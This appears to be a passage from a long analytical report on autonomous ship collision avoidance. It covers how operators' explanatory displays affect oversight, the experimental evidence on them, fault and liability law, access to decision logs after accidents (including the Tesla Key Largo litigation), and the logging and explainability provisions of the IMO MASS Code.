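An investigator trying to establish a cause wants every candidate manoeuvre, its scores and the software version. The operator only has to decide whether to accept the turn. A counterfactual about what the system would have done if the target had been moving at 12 knots instead of 11 is good evidence in an inquiry, but it would distract an operator who needs to know whether the ship will pass astern. A wrong explanation is also more dangerous on the bridge, because the operator may act on it at once, without checking it against the network as an investigator can.

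### Layers of information

Most research in this area measures *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Jose and colleagues follow the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and distinguish two ways to support it. Transparency means showing what the system perceives and is doing, and explainability means giving the objectives behind its actions. Other researchers use "transparency" for both.

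In a presentation for DNV, Koen van de Merwe (2023) divided an operator's display into four layers that follow the stages of the system's work. For the worked crossing, they might contain the following:

| Layer | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| Condition detection | Target 5.7 miles away to the north-east, steering west at 11 knots |
| Condition analysis | DCPA 0.25 miles, TCPA 20.8 minutes, own ship gives way |
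| Action planning | Turn to 030°, passing 1.33 miles away, astern of the target |
| Action control | Rudder 10° to starboard, ship turning |

*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), one of several papers behind this design, sets out how to choose the contents of each layer based on a study of what navigators need to know.

A conventional tracker and planner already calculate everything in the table, but with an end-to-end network, the first two layers could be as empty as the corresponding rows of its decision record.

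### What the experiments found

Researchers have proposed many displays for autonomous ships, such as coloured sectors for safe and dangerous courses, but have seldom measured how they affect operators. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025, repeats the criticism that most guidelines on transparency and trust are based on subjective experience. It also reports that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust.

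Some measurements come from other safety-critical industries. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 studies in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found that transparency had a promising effect on performance, without adding mental workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The effects appeared to depend on the task, so it is unclear whether they would carry over to collision avoidance at sea.

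Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, examined whether explanations help the people who supervise the ship. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use, then developed displays in workshops with five. In a controlled experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. The experiment is the best evidence for layered displays at sea, but its sample is small for such a strong conclusion.

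A second set of experiments gave a less favourable result. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) had nautical students and licensed navigators use explanatory layers of labels, diagrams and simulations in a simulator. They measured situation awareness by freezing the simulation and asking about the traffic, a standard technique. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But adding layers did not improve all levels of awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

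Passivity is worrying because the operator is there to disagree with the system when necessary. When a display makes the system's plan easy to follow, operators may be more likely to stop forming their own. They may also like a display that does little for their awareness, so a developer who relies on satisfaction ratings could choose the wrong display.

Some displays have no measurable effect on safety. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, gave participants a simple simulated collision-avoidance task and an aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. On some trials, the aid's recommendation came with a confidence measure that reflected the trial's difficulty. Participants who followed the aid passed other ships at safer distances, but the confidence measure did not make participants follow the aid more often overall or manoeuvre more safely.

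A good confidence display should make people follow the aid more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. These two changes could cancel out, so the unchanged compliance does not by itself mean the display failed. But if people had adjusted in this way, the manoeuvres should have become safer.

### What mariners say about explanations

The four officers in Jose and colleagues' study saw each comparison of manoeuvres shortly before the ship was due to act, because an explanation given during the turn would come too late to help anyone approve it. The officers found the comparisons useful for understanding the planner. They were less certain they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and their answers suggested that reading the explanations added to their workload.

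One officer paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the track on the screen was enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest that operators should be able to call up explanations on demand. This is sensible for an attentive officer, but one who wrongly thinks an encounter is simple will not call up an explanation.

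The study did not test the officers' speed, because they could pause and rewind the video. The video also showed a simulated boat only 8 metres long. One officer said comparisons might be more valuable on a large ship, where the choice of manoeuvre matters more because the ship responds slowly. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the approval may have come from the novelty of the display.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak, van Rooy and Saroukanoff, 2026) reports a larger but more limited survey, with 66 complete responses collected between December 2025 and April 2026. About half came from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of one clear encounter and one crowded one, described what they would do, and then saw advice from a "maritime assistant". The assistant displayed importance scores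 for speed and rudder, similar to the shares that attribution methods produce. It was not a working system, and the researchers had prepared its advice in advance.

Most respondents found the output easy to understand, but few changed their plans. Their trust was about the same in both encounters. On average, they were neutral about positive statements about the assistant and disagreed with statements that it was deceptive or unreliable. Neither age nor sea experience made a statistically significant difference to trust.

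None of this shows whether the explanations worked. The advice was always correct and the respondents had mostly judged the situations correctly already, so they had little reason to change their minds. Jirak and colleagues also measured trust only after respondents had seen the explanations, so there is nothing to compare it with.

The written comments are more informative. Respondents thought the assistant could give young officers confidence and free time to look more closely at the traffic. They also feared that juniors would stop judging traffic for themselves, that a faulty or jammed sensor would lead to wrong advice, and that another source of alarms would distract the bridge crew. Several doubted it could handle a sequence of encounters as well as an isolated one. These are predictions rather than measurements, but they come from people who know the job and are consistent with the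 passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed.

### Taking over from a system that usually works

Someone who has watched a system work correctly for months has little practice at noticing when it goes wrong. Passive monitoring can leave operators "out of the loop", meaning they no longer follow the situation closely enough to take control in time. Van de Merwe points out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that remote supervision assumes people ashore can perceive and understand enough to step in when needed.

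In the Tempe and Lake Erie accidents, neither supervisor was watching the surroundings. A better explanation on the screen would not have helped, because they first needed something to make them look.

Remote operation could make this more common. *Review of Explainable Decision Support* describes a "six-ships concept", in which one operator checks each of six ships for about ten minutes every hour, leaving each ship unwatched for about 50 minutes at a time. The worked crossing lasts 21 minutes, so it could begin and end between two checks. An operator called back by an alert would know nothing about the encounter. They would first need to see where the target was and how much time was left, and then any justification for the planned turn. According to the review, current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

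Operators can also make unsafe decisions about when to take control. They can take over unnecessarily or at the wrong time, or fail to take over when needed. The review cites an analysis that found about 51 per cent more scenarios that could lead to unsafe decisions under direct remote control than under supervision.

A useful explanation therefore has to help people tell good proposals from bad ones, which is different from making them trust the system more. The invented figures below show why, using operators who each receive 1,000 proposed manoeuvres, 10 of them dangerous.

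| | With display A | With display B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals stopped | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Safe proposals wrongly rejected | 40 of 990 | 5 of 990 |
| Proposals accepted | 952 | 992 |
| Correct decisions | 958 | 988 |

With Display B, users accept more proposals and make more correct decisions, and they would probably report more trust. But they also accept seven dangerous manoeuvres instead of two. A study can detect this difference only if it includes bad proposals and counts them separately.

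The survey by Jirak and colleagues included no bad advice. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the planner had perfect information about the other ships' positions, so the officers had no tracking errors to catch. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* describes an experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles, in which a software agent recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. Outside information made the agent's advice wrong in three missions out of eight. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

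This is encouraging, but an agent that is wrong in three cases out of eight gives people good reason to keep checking. A ship's planner should be wrong far less often. If it made one bad proposal in 100 encounters, each as long as the worked crossing, an operator would watch for about 35 hours on average before seeing one. Researchers can rarely keep navigators in a simulator for that long, and if they make failures more frequent, they remove the boredom they need to study.

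The type of automation may also matter. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on the operation of a simulated industrial plant. Transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the third experiment did not replicate the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. A system that plans and steers a course around traffic is more like the second kind, so the benefit may not transfer.

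Few studies have tested human takeover of an autonomous vessel on the water. Christensen and colleagues asked five participants to override a real autonomous vessel during a sea trial while imagining that they were in a control centre, responsible for ten ferries. The researchers interviewed them about situation awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the interface. Interviews with five people can reveal confusing parts of the interface but cannot establish how much an explanation shortens a takeover after a long, quiet watch.

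None of these experiments had navigators supervise a trained manoeuvring network over a long period. Most used simulated traffic and either a conventional planner or prepared advice, so the explanations could be correct by design. Nobody has measured how often navigators notice when an explanation misrepresents how a trained network reached its decision.

### What to display and what to log

On this evidence, an operator's display should start with the ships the system has detected, the danger it has calculated, and the planned track with its expected passing distance. Measurements from the experiment with 34 navigators give some support to layering information this way, and Madsen and colleagues found that navigators prefer help with projection. Comparisons with alternative manoeuvres are worth offering in heavy traffic, though this is based on the opinion of four officers. Confidence figures,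 importance scores, and Yoshioka and Hashimoto's danger values have no demonstrated benefit in collision avoidance.

The decision record should include whatever the operator sees. Suppose a planner proposes the 5-degree starboard turn in the worked crossing and the operator approves it. The screen reads "Target crossing from starboard. Own ship gives way and turns to starboard." This is true, but the turn leads to a passing distance of about 40 metres. Investigators should ask why the operator accepted that distance if the screen displayed it, or turn to the display's designer if it did not.

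Replaying the navigation software may not reproduce the original explanation. LIME, for example, uses random variations of the input, so a second run can produce different weights. The ship or the remote centre should therefore store the explanation itself, with the time it appeared and, if it was available only on demand, whether the operator opened it. Storing a 200-byte sentence every five seconds would take about 104 megabytes over 30 days.

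The images that remote centres should already record under the UK code can also change what an operator does. In a simulator test that *Review of Explainable Decision Support* describes, an operator who had a limited camera view as well as radar data slowed down before turning sharply, a more cautious manoeuvre than with radar data alone. The operator said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

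A display log can be used to defend an operator whose screen showed no warning, or as evidence against one who had a clear warning and several minutes to act. It cannot prove that the operator read or understood what the screen showed.

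## Who can obtain and contest the record after an accident

After a collision, the shipowner, the company that runs the remote operations centre and the maker of the navigation software may each hold part of the record, and all three may be defendants. An operator whose screen showed no warning can prove it from the display log only if the company holding the log hands it over.

Due process here means that people know the case against them, see the evidence and can challenge it. Recording a ship's decisions is fairer to everyone only if both sides can check the record. Supporters of recording say that a court can then check a decision instead of relying on memory, but a company that controls the log can search it for helpful entries, disclose only those and say that nothing else exists. The company can also know what happened before regulators do, as Cruise's staff did when their robotaxi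 dragged a pedestrian.

### Fault when software steers

Access to evidence matters more in shipping than in some other fields because liability for a collision generally depends on fault. Many countries, though not the United States, apply a 1910 convention under which each ship is liable in proportion to its fault. If the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss.

Suppose the worked crossing ends in a collision that costs the target's owner $6 million and own ship's owner $2 million. If a court puts 75 per cent of the fault on own ship, its owner owes $4.5 million and recovers $0.5 million, a net payment of $4 million. If fault is equal, the net payment is $2 million. If nobody can establish the cause, it is zero. The two ships' tracks would probably rule out a zero payment, since own ship had to give way, but a log could still change the amount by millions. An owner who expects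 the log to be damaging therefore has a financial reason to delay finding it.

*Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (Carey, 2023) traces fault in collisions back to the medieval sea codes. Under the Rolls of Oléron, from around 1150, the crew of a ship that struck a moored one swore on the Gospels that they had not done it deliberately, and the two sides then split the damage equally. Carey calls this an unrealistic measure of liability. A court that accepted an operator's own summary of its log, without letting anyone check it, would still be relying on one side's word, much as the medieval rule relied on the crew's oath.

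Modern law instead judges conduct by an objective standard, such as compliance with the COLREGs. Sir Nigel Teare, an experienced admiralty judge, has asked what happens when software, rather than a second mate, makes the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (2023) reports that he started from the case of the *CMA CGM Libra*, a container ship that ran aground off Xiamen in 2011. The English courts held that a defective passage plan, the route prepared before sailing, had made the ship unseaworthy, so cargo owners could refuse to contribute to the salvage costs.

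Teare gave two possible answers for software, quoted in Baird Maritime's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability*. A defect in the software would presumably make the ship unseaworthy, as faulty equipment does, but the owner would have breached the duty of due diligence only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. An error by "the artificial intelligence of the computer" might instead count as negligent navigation, as if the officer of the watch had made it. Maritime Journal's *Autonomous ship errors* discusses his address in the context of the Hague Rules, which govern many contracts to carry cargo and excuse the owner from liability for cargo loss or damage caused by the crew's negligent navigation.

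Courts now hear from former masters and marine engineers, but they would need software engineers to say which kind of error had occurred. Teare suspected it would be difficult to prove that an owner had been negligent in monitoring the software.

His distinction is hard to apply to a trained network. A network that wrongly holds its course will usually do so again given the same inputs, and so will every copy in the fleet. That makes the error look more like a defect than like the misjudgment of an officer, who may judge the next crossing well. Replays could show how far the error extends, but only to someone with access to the software.

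Teare was speaking about cargo and salvage costs. The same labels have different effects when one ship claims against another:

| How the law treats the software | Cargo owner's claim | Other ship's claim |
|---|---|---|
| As crew | The shipowner usually escapes liability for negligent navigation | The shipowner answers for the software's bad seamanship, as it would for an officer's |
| As equipment | The shipowner is liable if due diligence before the voyage would have revealed the defect | The shipowner is liable if it chose, maintained or monitored the software carelessly |
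| Under strict liability | Would require a change to the Hague Rules | The shipowner pays for the harm even if nobody was careless |

A shipowner would therefore prefer the software to count as crew in a claim by the cargo owners and as equipment in a claim by the other ship's owner. No court appears to have settled the question in a collision case.

Whether the software counts as crew or equipment also determines how much evidence a claimant from the other ship needs. If it counts as crew, the record of the encounter may be enough, because the court can compare the manoeuvre with what a competent officer would have done. If it counts as equipment, the claimant has to show what the owner knew or should have known. A claimant with only the final half-hour of data would probably lose, so they also need to request alerts from earlier voyages, test reports, the update history and the maker's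 warnings to its customers.

Strict liability would spare the claimant most of this work. Carey lists five reasons the legal scholar Barış Soyer has given for it. Complex software makes it slow and expensive to divide fault among the parties. A program's decisions may reflect its designer's ethical values, which a court would find hard to judge. A self-learning system may act against its designer's intentions. The public is less used to the risks of machines than to those of people, and may accept autonomous ships more readily if compensation is assured. The last reason concerns the purpose of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), which also depends on judges' views of policy.

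The argument from self-teaching is weaker when the maker trains the network ashore and leaves it unchanged until the next update. The argument from cost is strong, particularly when a large autonomous ship sinks a small fishing business's boat. Carey concludes that strict liability may be the logical solution, though with some difficulty. But an owner who paid under such a rule would still need the record to recover the money from the software's maker, and a court would still have to decide how much the other ship contributed to the accident. The rule also would not help a master who faces a criminal charge or the loss of a certificate.

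### The master's responsibility and the log

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene when necessary (paragraph 8.7.3). Paragraph 14.2.1 makes the master responsible for safe operation at all times. The master may be in a remote operations centre unless there are people on board. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment.

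Suppose a master ashore takes command at 14:00, and the crossing in the worked example begins three minutes later. The master is responsible for a choice made by software that other people designed, trained and installed. Under the Code, a handover should allow the new master enough time to understand the situation. To show that this one did not, the master needs the time of the handover and a record of what the screens displayed. To argue that the override failed, the master would need records of the override command from both ends of the link.

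However, IMO's paragraph 9.10.5 provides for only two recipients of logged data, which should go on request to the Administration (the government of the ship's flag state) and to other marine investigation authorities. Neither that paragraph nor the chapters on manning, security and navigation give the master, the remote operator or the other ship a right to the log after an accident. One provision gives the master access to alerts at all times, but it concerns running the ship. Another says that the navigation system should make its information and analysis accessible "as necessary", without saying to whom.

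The Code's section on logging also refers to IMO's 2002 guidelines on the ownership and recovery of voyage data recorders. Under those guidelines, the shipowner owns the recorder's data, and investigators should give the owner an early copy. National law governs anyone else's access.

This arrangement puts the master at a disadvantage. A flag state that may withdraw the master's certificate can ask for the log, and the owner already has it. The master has to request it from an employer that may benefit from blaming the master, or from a remote operations company in another country. The owner of the other ship has no easier access to the log but can usually afford to sue. National courts may order disclosure in either case. A future binding code could avoid much of that litigation by requiring that the master and the other ship receive a copy of the encounter's record when the authorities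 do.

### What safety investigators hold back

IMO's Casualty Investigation Code, whose main provisions have bound states since 2010, largely prevents a master or an opposing owner from getting the evidence from the safety investigation instead. The Code keeps safety investigations separate from proceedings about blame, though investigators should still report a cause fully even if readers could infer fault from it.

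The separation exists because people speak more freely when their words cannot be used against them. When a remote operator admits silencing an alarm, investigators can act on that across the industry. But if the admission leads to a prosecution, other operators who learn of it may tell investigators nothing. The Code therefore recommends restricting the release of interviews, communications between people operating the ship, investigators' analysis and data from the voyage data recorder. It also recommends that, as far as national law allows, incriminating evidence a person was legally compelled to give should not be used in proceedings against them.

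This protection makes it harder for defendants and claimants to use investigators' findings in court. UK law generally bars the MAIB's reports from proceedings about blame or liability unless a court decides otherwise. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil claims for damages, although parties can use investigators' factual findings. If investigators discover that a display hid the target behind a menu, the master cannot simply submit their report as evidence. The master's lawyers must find an expert, obtain the software and prove the point again. Yet anyone can read the published report, including the parts that reflect badly on the master. In the UK, people whose reputation a report may damage can comment on a draft, but they cannot cross-examine the investigators.

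The reason for protecting interviews applies much less to a machine's log, because a planner records its candidate manoeuvres whether or not anyone will use them in court. The English High Court made a similar distinction in 2016, after a vintage jet crashed during the 2015 Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. The police had asked for the investigators' evidence. The court released film from cameras in the cockpit but refused to release the pilot's interviews or the results of later tests.

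If courts took the same approach to ships, an opposing party would have a good chance of obtaining a decision log, but perhaps not the investigators' replay of it. Each side would then have to pay for its own replay. The distinction is also less clear in a remote operations centre, where the recording of an automated decision may include the voices of the people who watched it.

### The Key Largo crash data

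The best-documented legal dispute over this kind of evidence concerns a car. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla.

The plaintiffs wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer assembles after a crash. It is fairly close to a decision record, and Tesla can turn it into a video showing what the car detected, processed and commanded. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the search for it. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identifiers, found no snapshot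 and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had already produced all the log data it had.

Three months later, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the complete snapshot. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had the data throughout the case.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had uploaded the snapshot, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Marking a file for deletion doesn't immediately erase it, and a hacker known online as greentheonly found the data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's storage. Tesla had earlier proposed switching on the original computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because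 starting it could trigger a software update that overwrote the evidence. Investigators should likewise copy the storage of a ship's navigation computer before anyone restarts it.

The police had nearly obtained the data five years earlier. About two months after the crash, their investigator took both of the car's main computers to a Tesla service centre, where one of the company's lawyers had arranged a meeting. The technician concentrated on the computer that did not hold the snapshot and told him that the data was corrupted. Investigators who rely on the manufacturer to read a machine's data may not know what to ask for.

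The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused their request to enter judgment against the company or treat the alleged defect as proved. She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data but saw too little evidence that it had acted wilfully, and she noted that the plaintiffs had the snapshot in time for the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and testing it. A finding of "willful" violations came in a different Florida case, which CleanTechnica (2025) describes, although Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says that the judge in this trial later sanctioned Tesla for them.

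At trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. In the video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds ahead at 62 miles per hour. Tesla argued that the driver, who was reaching for a dropped phone, would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The data did not settle which argument was right, but it gave both sides the same facts, as due process requires.

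In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault and awarded $243 million against it, including about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla complained that the evidence about missing data was prejudicial and irrelevant (Fortune, 2025). *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the plaintiffs defended the verdict in September. In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to set it aside, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

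The case shows that an opponent can obtain a machine's record from an unhelpful holder, but that this can take a lot of luck. The police had kept the computers for five years, nobody had overwritten the data, and the plaintiffs found someone with rare skills. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. After an accident at sea, the ship's computer might be on the seabed. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a crashed Tesla sends some of its operating data to the company. A ship may also send data ashore, so anyone seeking its log should ask for any copies held there as well.

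### Proving what a machine did

In English collision claims, shipowners must already disclose electronic track data early in the case, so each side sees the other's recorded movements before settling its own account of the collision. This is a useful precedent, but to help with an autonomous ship, the duty would have to cover decision records as well as tracks.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court may also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

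Claimants can also benefit from a presumption when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult, even after disclosure, to prove a defect or its connection with the harm. They must still show that the defect or connection is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

A fisherman injured by an autonomous ship could use these rules against the maker of its navigation software. But the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the target ship's owner in the example above could not use them to claim the $6 million in ship repairs. The European Commission had proposed separate disclosure rules for fault-based claims involving high-risk AI, but it abandoned that proposal in 2025.

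English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours whoever produces the log. If a shipowner's log records the target's speed as 11 knots, the owner does not first have to prove that the tracker was reliable. The other side has to raise a doubt, and to do that it may need the tracker's fault history, which the owner or the maker will have.

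In the Post Office scandal, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, in many cases on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that later proved faulty. The Post Office and its supplier held the records of the system's errors. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases that a computer was working correctly. A ship's collision log deserves no stronger presumption of reliability than an accounting system's records. A court could reasonably require anyone relying on the log to first disclose the software version, known faults and clock errors, all of which take little effort to provide.

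In the United States, a judicial committee published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in August 2025. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would require an expert. The court would then have to apply the tests for expert evidence, including whether the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

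Under such a rule, a ship's time log might need little scrutiny, while a program's conclusion that the other ship caused the collision would need a lot. A language model's written rationale for a turn should get the same scrutiny as the program's conclusion. The proposal governs whether a court admits evidence, but it would not by itself give an opponent the software needed to show that the method was unreliable.

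None of these rules fully deals with a log that has disappeared. A court may draw an unfavourable conclusion from its absence, particularly if the owner had a duty to keep it. That is fair to the other ship, but the court should not hold the missing log against a master whose employer lost the data.

### Trade secrets and security

Makers have good commercial and security reasons not to hand over everything. A trained policy may represent years of simulation but fit on a memory stick, so a single leak could give a competitor the product. An attacker with an exact copy of a detector could search in private for a pattern that makes it miss a ship, then use that pattern against every vessel with the same version. IMO recognises the general concern in paragraph 12.3.2.4, under which exchanges of security-related information should take account of how sensitive the information is and who is authorised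 to see it.

The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for the network's parameters than for the record of one encounter. The tracks, the calculated DCPA, the alerts, the commands and the images on the operator's screen reveal little that a competitor could use, and they are the evidence that a master or the people acting for another ship need first. A maker that refuses to release them because its network is secret is withholding more than protecting that secret requires.

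Replaying a decision requires the software, but the opposing party does not need its own copy. A court can appoint an independent expert to run it on a secure machine. *Order Granting Sanctions* (2026) describes an unrelated US case in which a court appointed a neutral forensic examiner to establish when a city had altered or created documents. The court appointed the examiner in May 2022 and was still dealing with sanctions in February 2026, so a neutral expert does not solve the problem of a party that won't cooperate.

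For the replay to be fair, each side must be able to choose tests. If only the maker chooses, the expert may accurately report a hundred crossings in which the ship turned in time and still give a one-sided picture. The other ship's lawyers should be able to ask for tests with the target at 10.8 knots, a delayed radar report or a dimmer image, and the expert should report every result, including those unfavorable to the side that requested the test.

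A confidentiality order can allow closer inspection. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that a defendant's experts should have access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program under such an order, although the maker had argued that the code was a trade secret. The court's reasoning suits a criminal case against a ship's master particularly well, because the master could otherwise be convicted on evidence that he or she had no way to test.

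Some orders let only lawyers and experts see the material. That may be acceptable for parameters, which would mean nothing to the master, but not for the display log. The master may be the only person who can say that a symbol normally flashes or that the range setting was unusual, and a lawyer cannot ask about such details without being allowed to show the master the screen.

Someone has to take custody of the record first, because an order made a year later cannot restore an overwritten disk. In the Key Largo case, the police served as neutral custodians largely by chance. After a ship collision, an independent body could take sealed copies of the onboard storage, the logs kept ashore and the software version, while the owner kept working copies. Hashes would show whether anyone had changed the copies since. The body should not be the owner's insurer or the company that certified the navigation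 system, since both may have an interest in the outcome. A court or a government laboratory would be a better choice, provided it released the copies to both sides on the same terms.

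## What regulators require and what they can check

A custodian can preserve only what the ship recorded, and an expert can replay a decision only if the maker has kept the software. Whether the records and software are available depends largely on what the authorities required before the ship sailed.

A rule that a navigation system must be explainable is easy to write, but the surveyor who boards the ship has to know what to inspect and what result would count as a failure. One test of such a rule is whether two competent surveyors, working separately on the same ship, would reach the same verdict. They would agree on whether a log goes back 30 days, but they might disagree on whether a neural network is "explainable", because one might accept design documents while the other might ask why the ship made a particular turn.

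### Which ships the MASS Code covers

IMO (2026) adopted the MASS Code through a resolution that invites governments to implement it, and nearly every provision of the Code uses the word "should". A flag state can make the Code a condition of registration under its own law, or ignore it. Departing from the Code does not in itself put an owner in breach of a treaty, but the ship must still comply with the COLREGs and with SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety.

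The Code applies to cargo ships within the scope of SOLAS, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The resolution invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have covered NOAA's research craft on Lake Erie or the US Navy's drone boats. The uncrewed survey vessels in the other known accidents were probably too small for the Code to apply.

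### Two meanings of "explainable"

IMO asks for explainability only in paragraph 10.4, whose two sentences call for different things. Under the first, software should be transparent and explainable throughout its operational life and "for all decision-making processes", which, read alone, covers every turn the ship makes. Under the second, the purpose is for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, and to be able to audit the methods, data sources and design documents. All of this concerns the technology in general, so a maker could provide it without explaining any individual turn.

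Whether a trained policy can comply depends on which reading applies. Larsen and colleagues published their agent's inputs, reward formula and training procedure, so an auditor could follow how they built it. With some instruction for the crew, the agent would probably satisfy a demand for understanding and auditable methods, but it would fail a demand for the reasons behind each manoeuvre.

Makers will prefer the weaker reading, and the wording supports it, because the sentence about personnel reads like a definition of what comes before it. Chapter 4 defines 44 terms, but not "explainable" or "transparent". The Code also does not identify the relevant personnel, who could be operators, surveyors or accident investigators.

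In a single sentence, paragraph 9.13 adds that designers should maintain transparency in operations and decision-making. It doesn't specify what has to be visible, or to whom. The accountability provision, paragraph 10.5, has more substance because it calls for audits, impact assessments and oversight by the companies that develop, deploy or operate the software. It also requires the software to be traceable, but only to those companies. A claimant could use this to find out who is responsible for a program, but the provision doesn't give anyone a way to trace a turn to starboard back to a radar echo.

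The Code includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful. A maker could display a language model's rationale for every manoeuvre and obtain a certificate without checking whether a different rationale would have changed the manoeuvre.

### What counts as a complete record

The logging provisions come closer to requiring a decision record. Systems should store data for at least 30 days, and paragraph 9.10.4 calls for enough detail "to restore a complete record" of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decision-making where applicable.

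This sentence requires more than the VDR standard does, and it is the most useful one in the Code for finding out why a ship turned. Its value depends on what "complete" means. For the worked crossing, one maker might log the fused track, the DCPA, every rejected manoeuvre and the software version. Another might consider "14:03:20, autonomous mode, new heading 030°" a complete record. IMO lists no fields and sets no sampling rate, and it requires only that the format be "appropriate". A footnote refers to the VDR standard, which was not designed for planners.

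A ship could comply by restoring a perfect record of everything its software did, even if nobody could run that software again to replay a decision. No provision requires the maker to keep old versions of the software or to give investigators a working copy.

Paragraph 9.10.6 applies the SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders to all autonomous ships. This may extend the requirement to carry a recorder to autonomous cargo ships below 3,000 gross tonnage, a size at which cargo ships are currently exempt. These ships may remain exempt if a flag state decides that the tonnage limit still applies.

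IMO is stricter about data stored ashore than on board. A remote operations centre should keep its data in "reliable and tamper-proof storage", whereas a ship needs only a means to protect its data during an incident and retrieve it afterwards. IMO doesn't specify a method, such as hashes or signatures, for either.

### Oversight that a surveyor could test

The people in charge should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and override it if necessary (paragraph 8.7.1). They should also always be able and prepared to take over (paragraph 8.7.2).

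To "verify" that a 30-degree turn is right, an operator needs at least the radar picture behind the planner's track. A screen that shows only the chosen course is not enough. An operator who looks at each of six ships for ten minutes an hour is hardly always prepared to take over. A strict flag state could refuse that arrangement under paragraph 8.7.2, while a lenient one could accept it, assuming that an alert will bring the operator back in time.

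Other parts of the oversight regime are easy to inspect. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. A surveyor can use it and time the response. When an audible alert sounds, the display that the alert refers to should show the cause on request. A surveyor can check this by triggering a collision alarm and requesting the cause.

IMO also wants remote operators to help validate the system in realistic scenarios before certification. A sensible flag state would include some deliberately bad manoeuvres in those scenarios and count how many the operators stop, though the Code doesn't require this.

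The navigation chapter may do more for explanation than paragraph 10.4, although it never uses the word "explainable". Under this chapter, an autonomous navigation system should continuously analyse the situation and predict how it will develop, and any action to avoid a collision should be "based on an assessment of the risk". A conventional planner works this way, but Larsen and colleagues' trained policy produces no separate forecast or risk figure.

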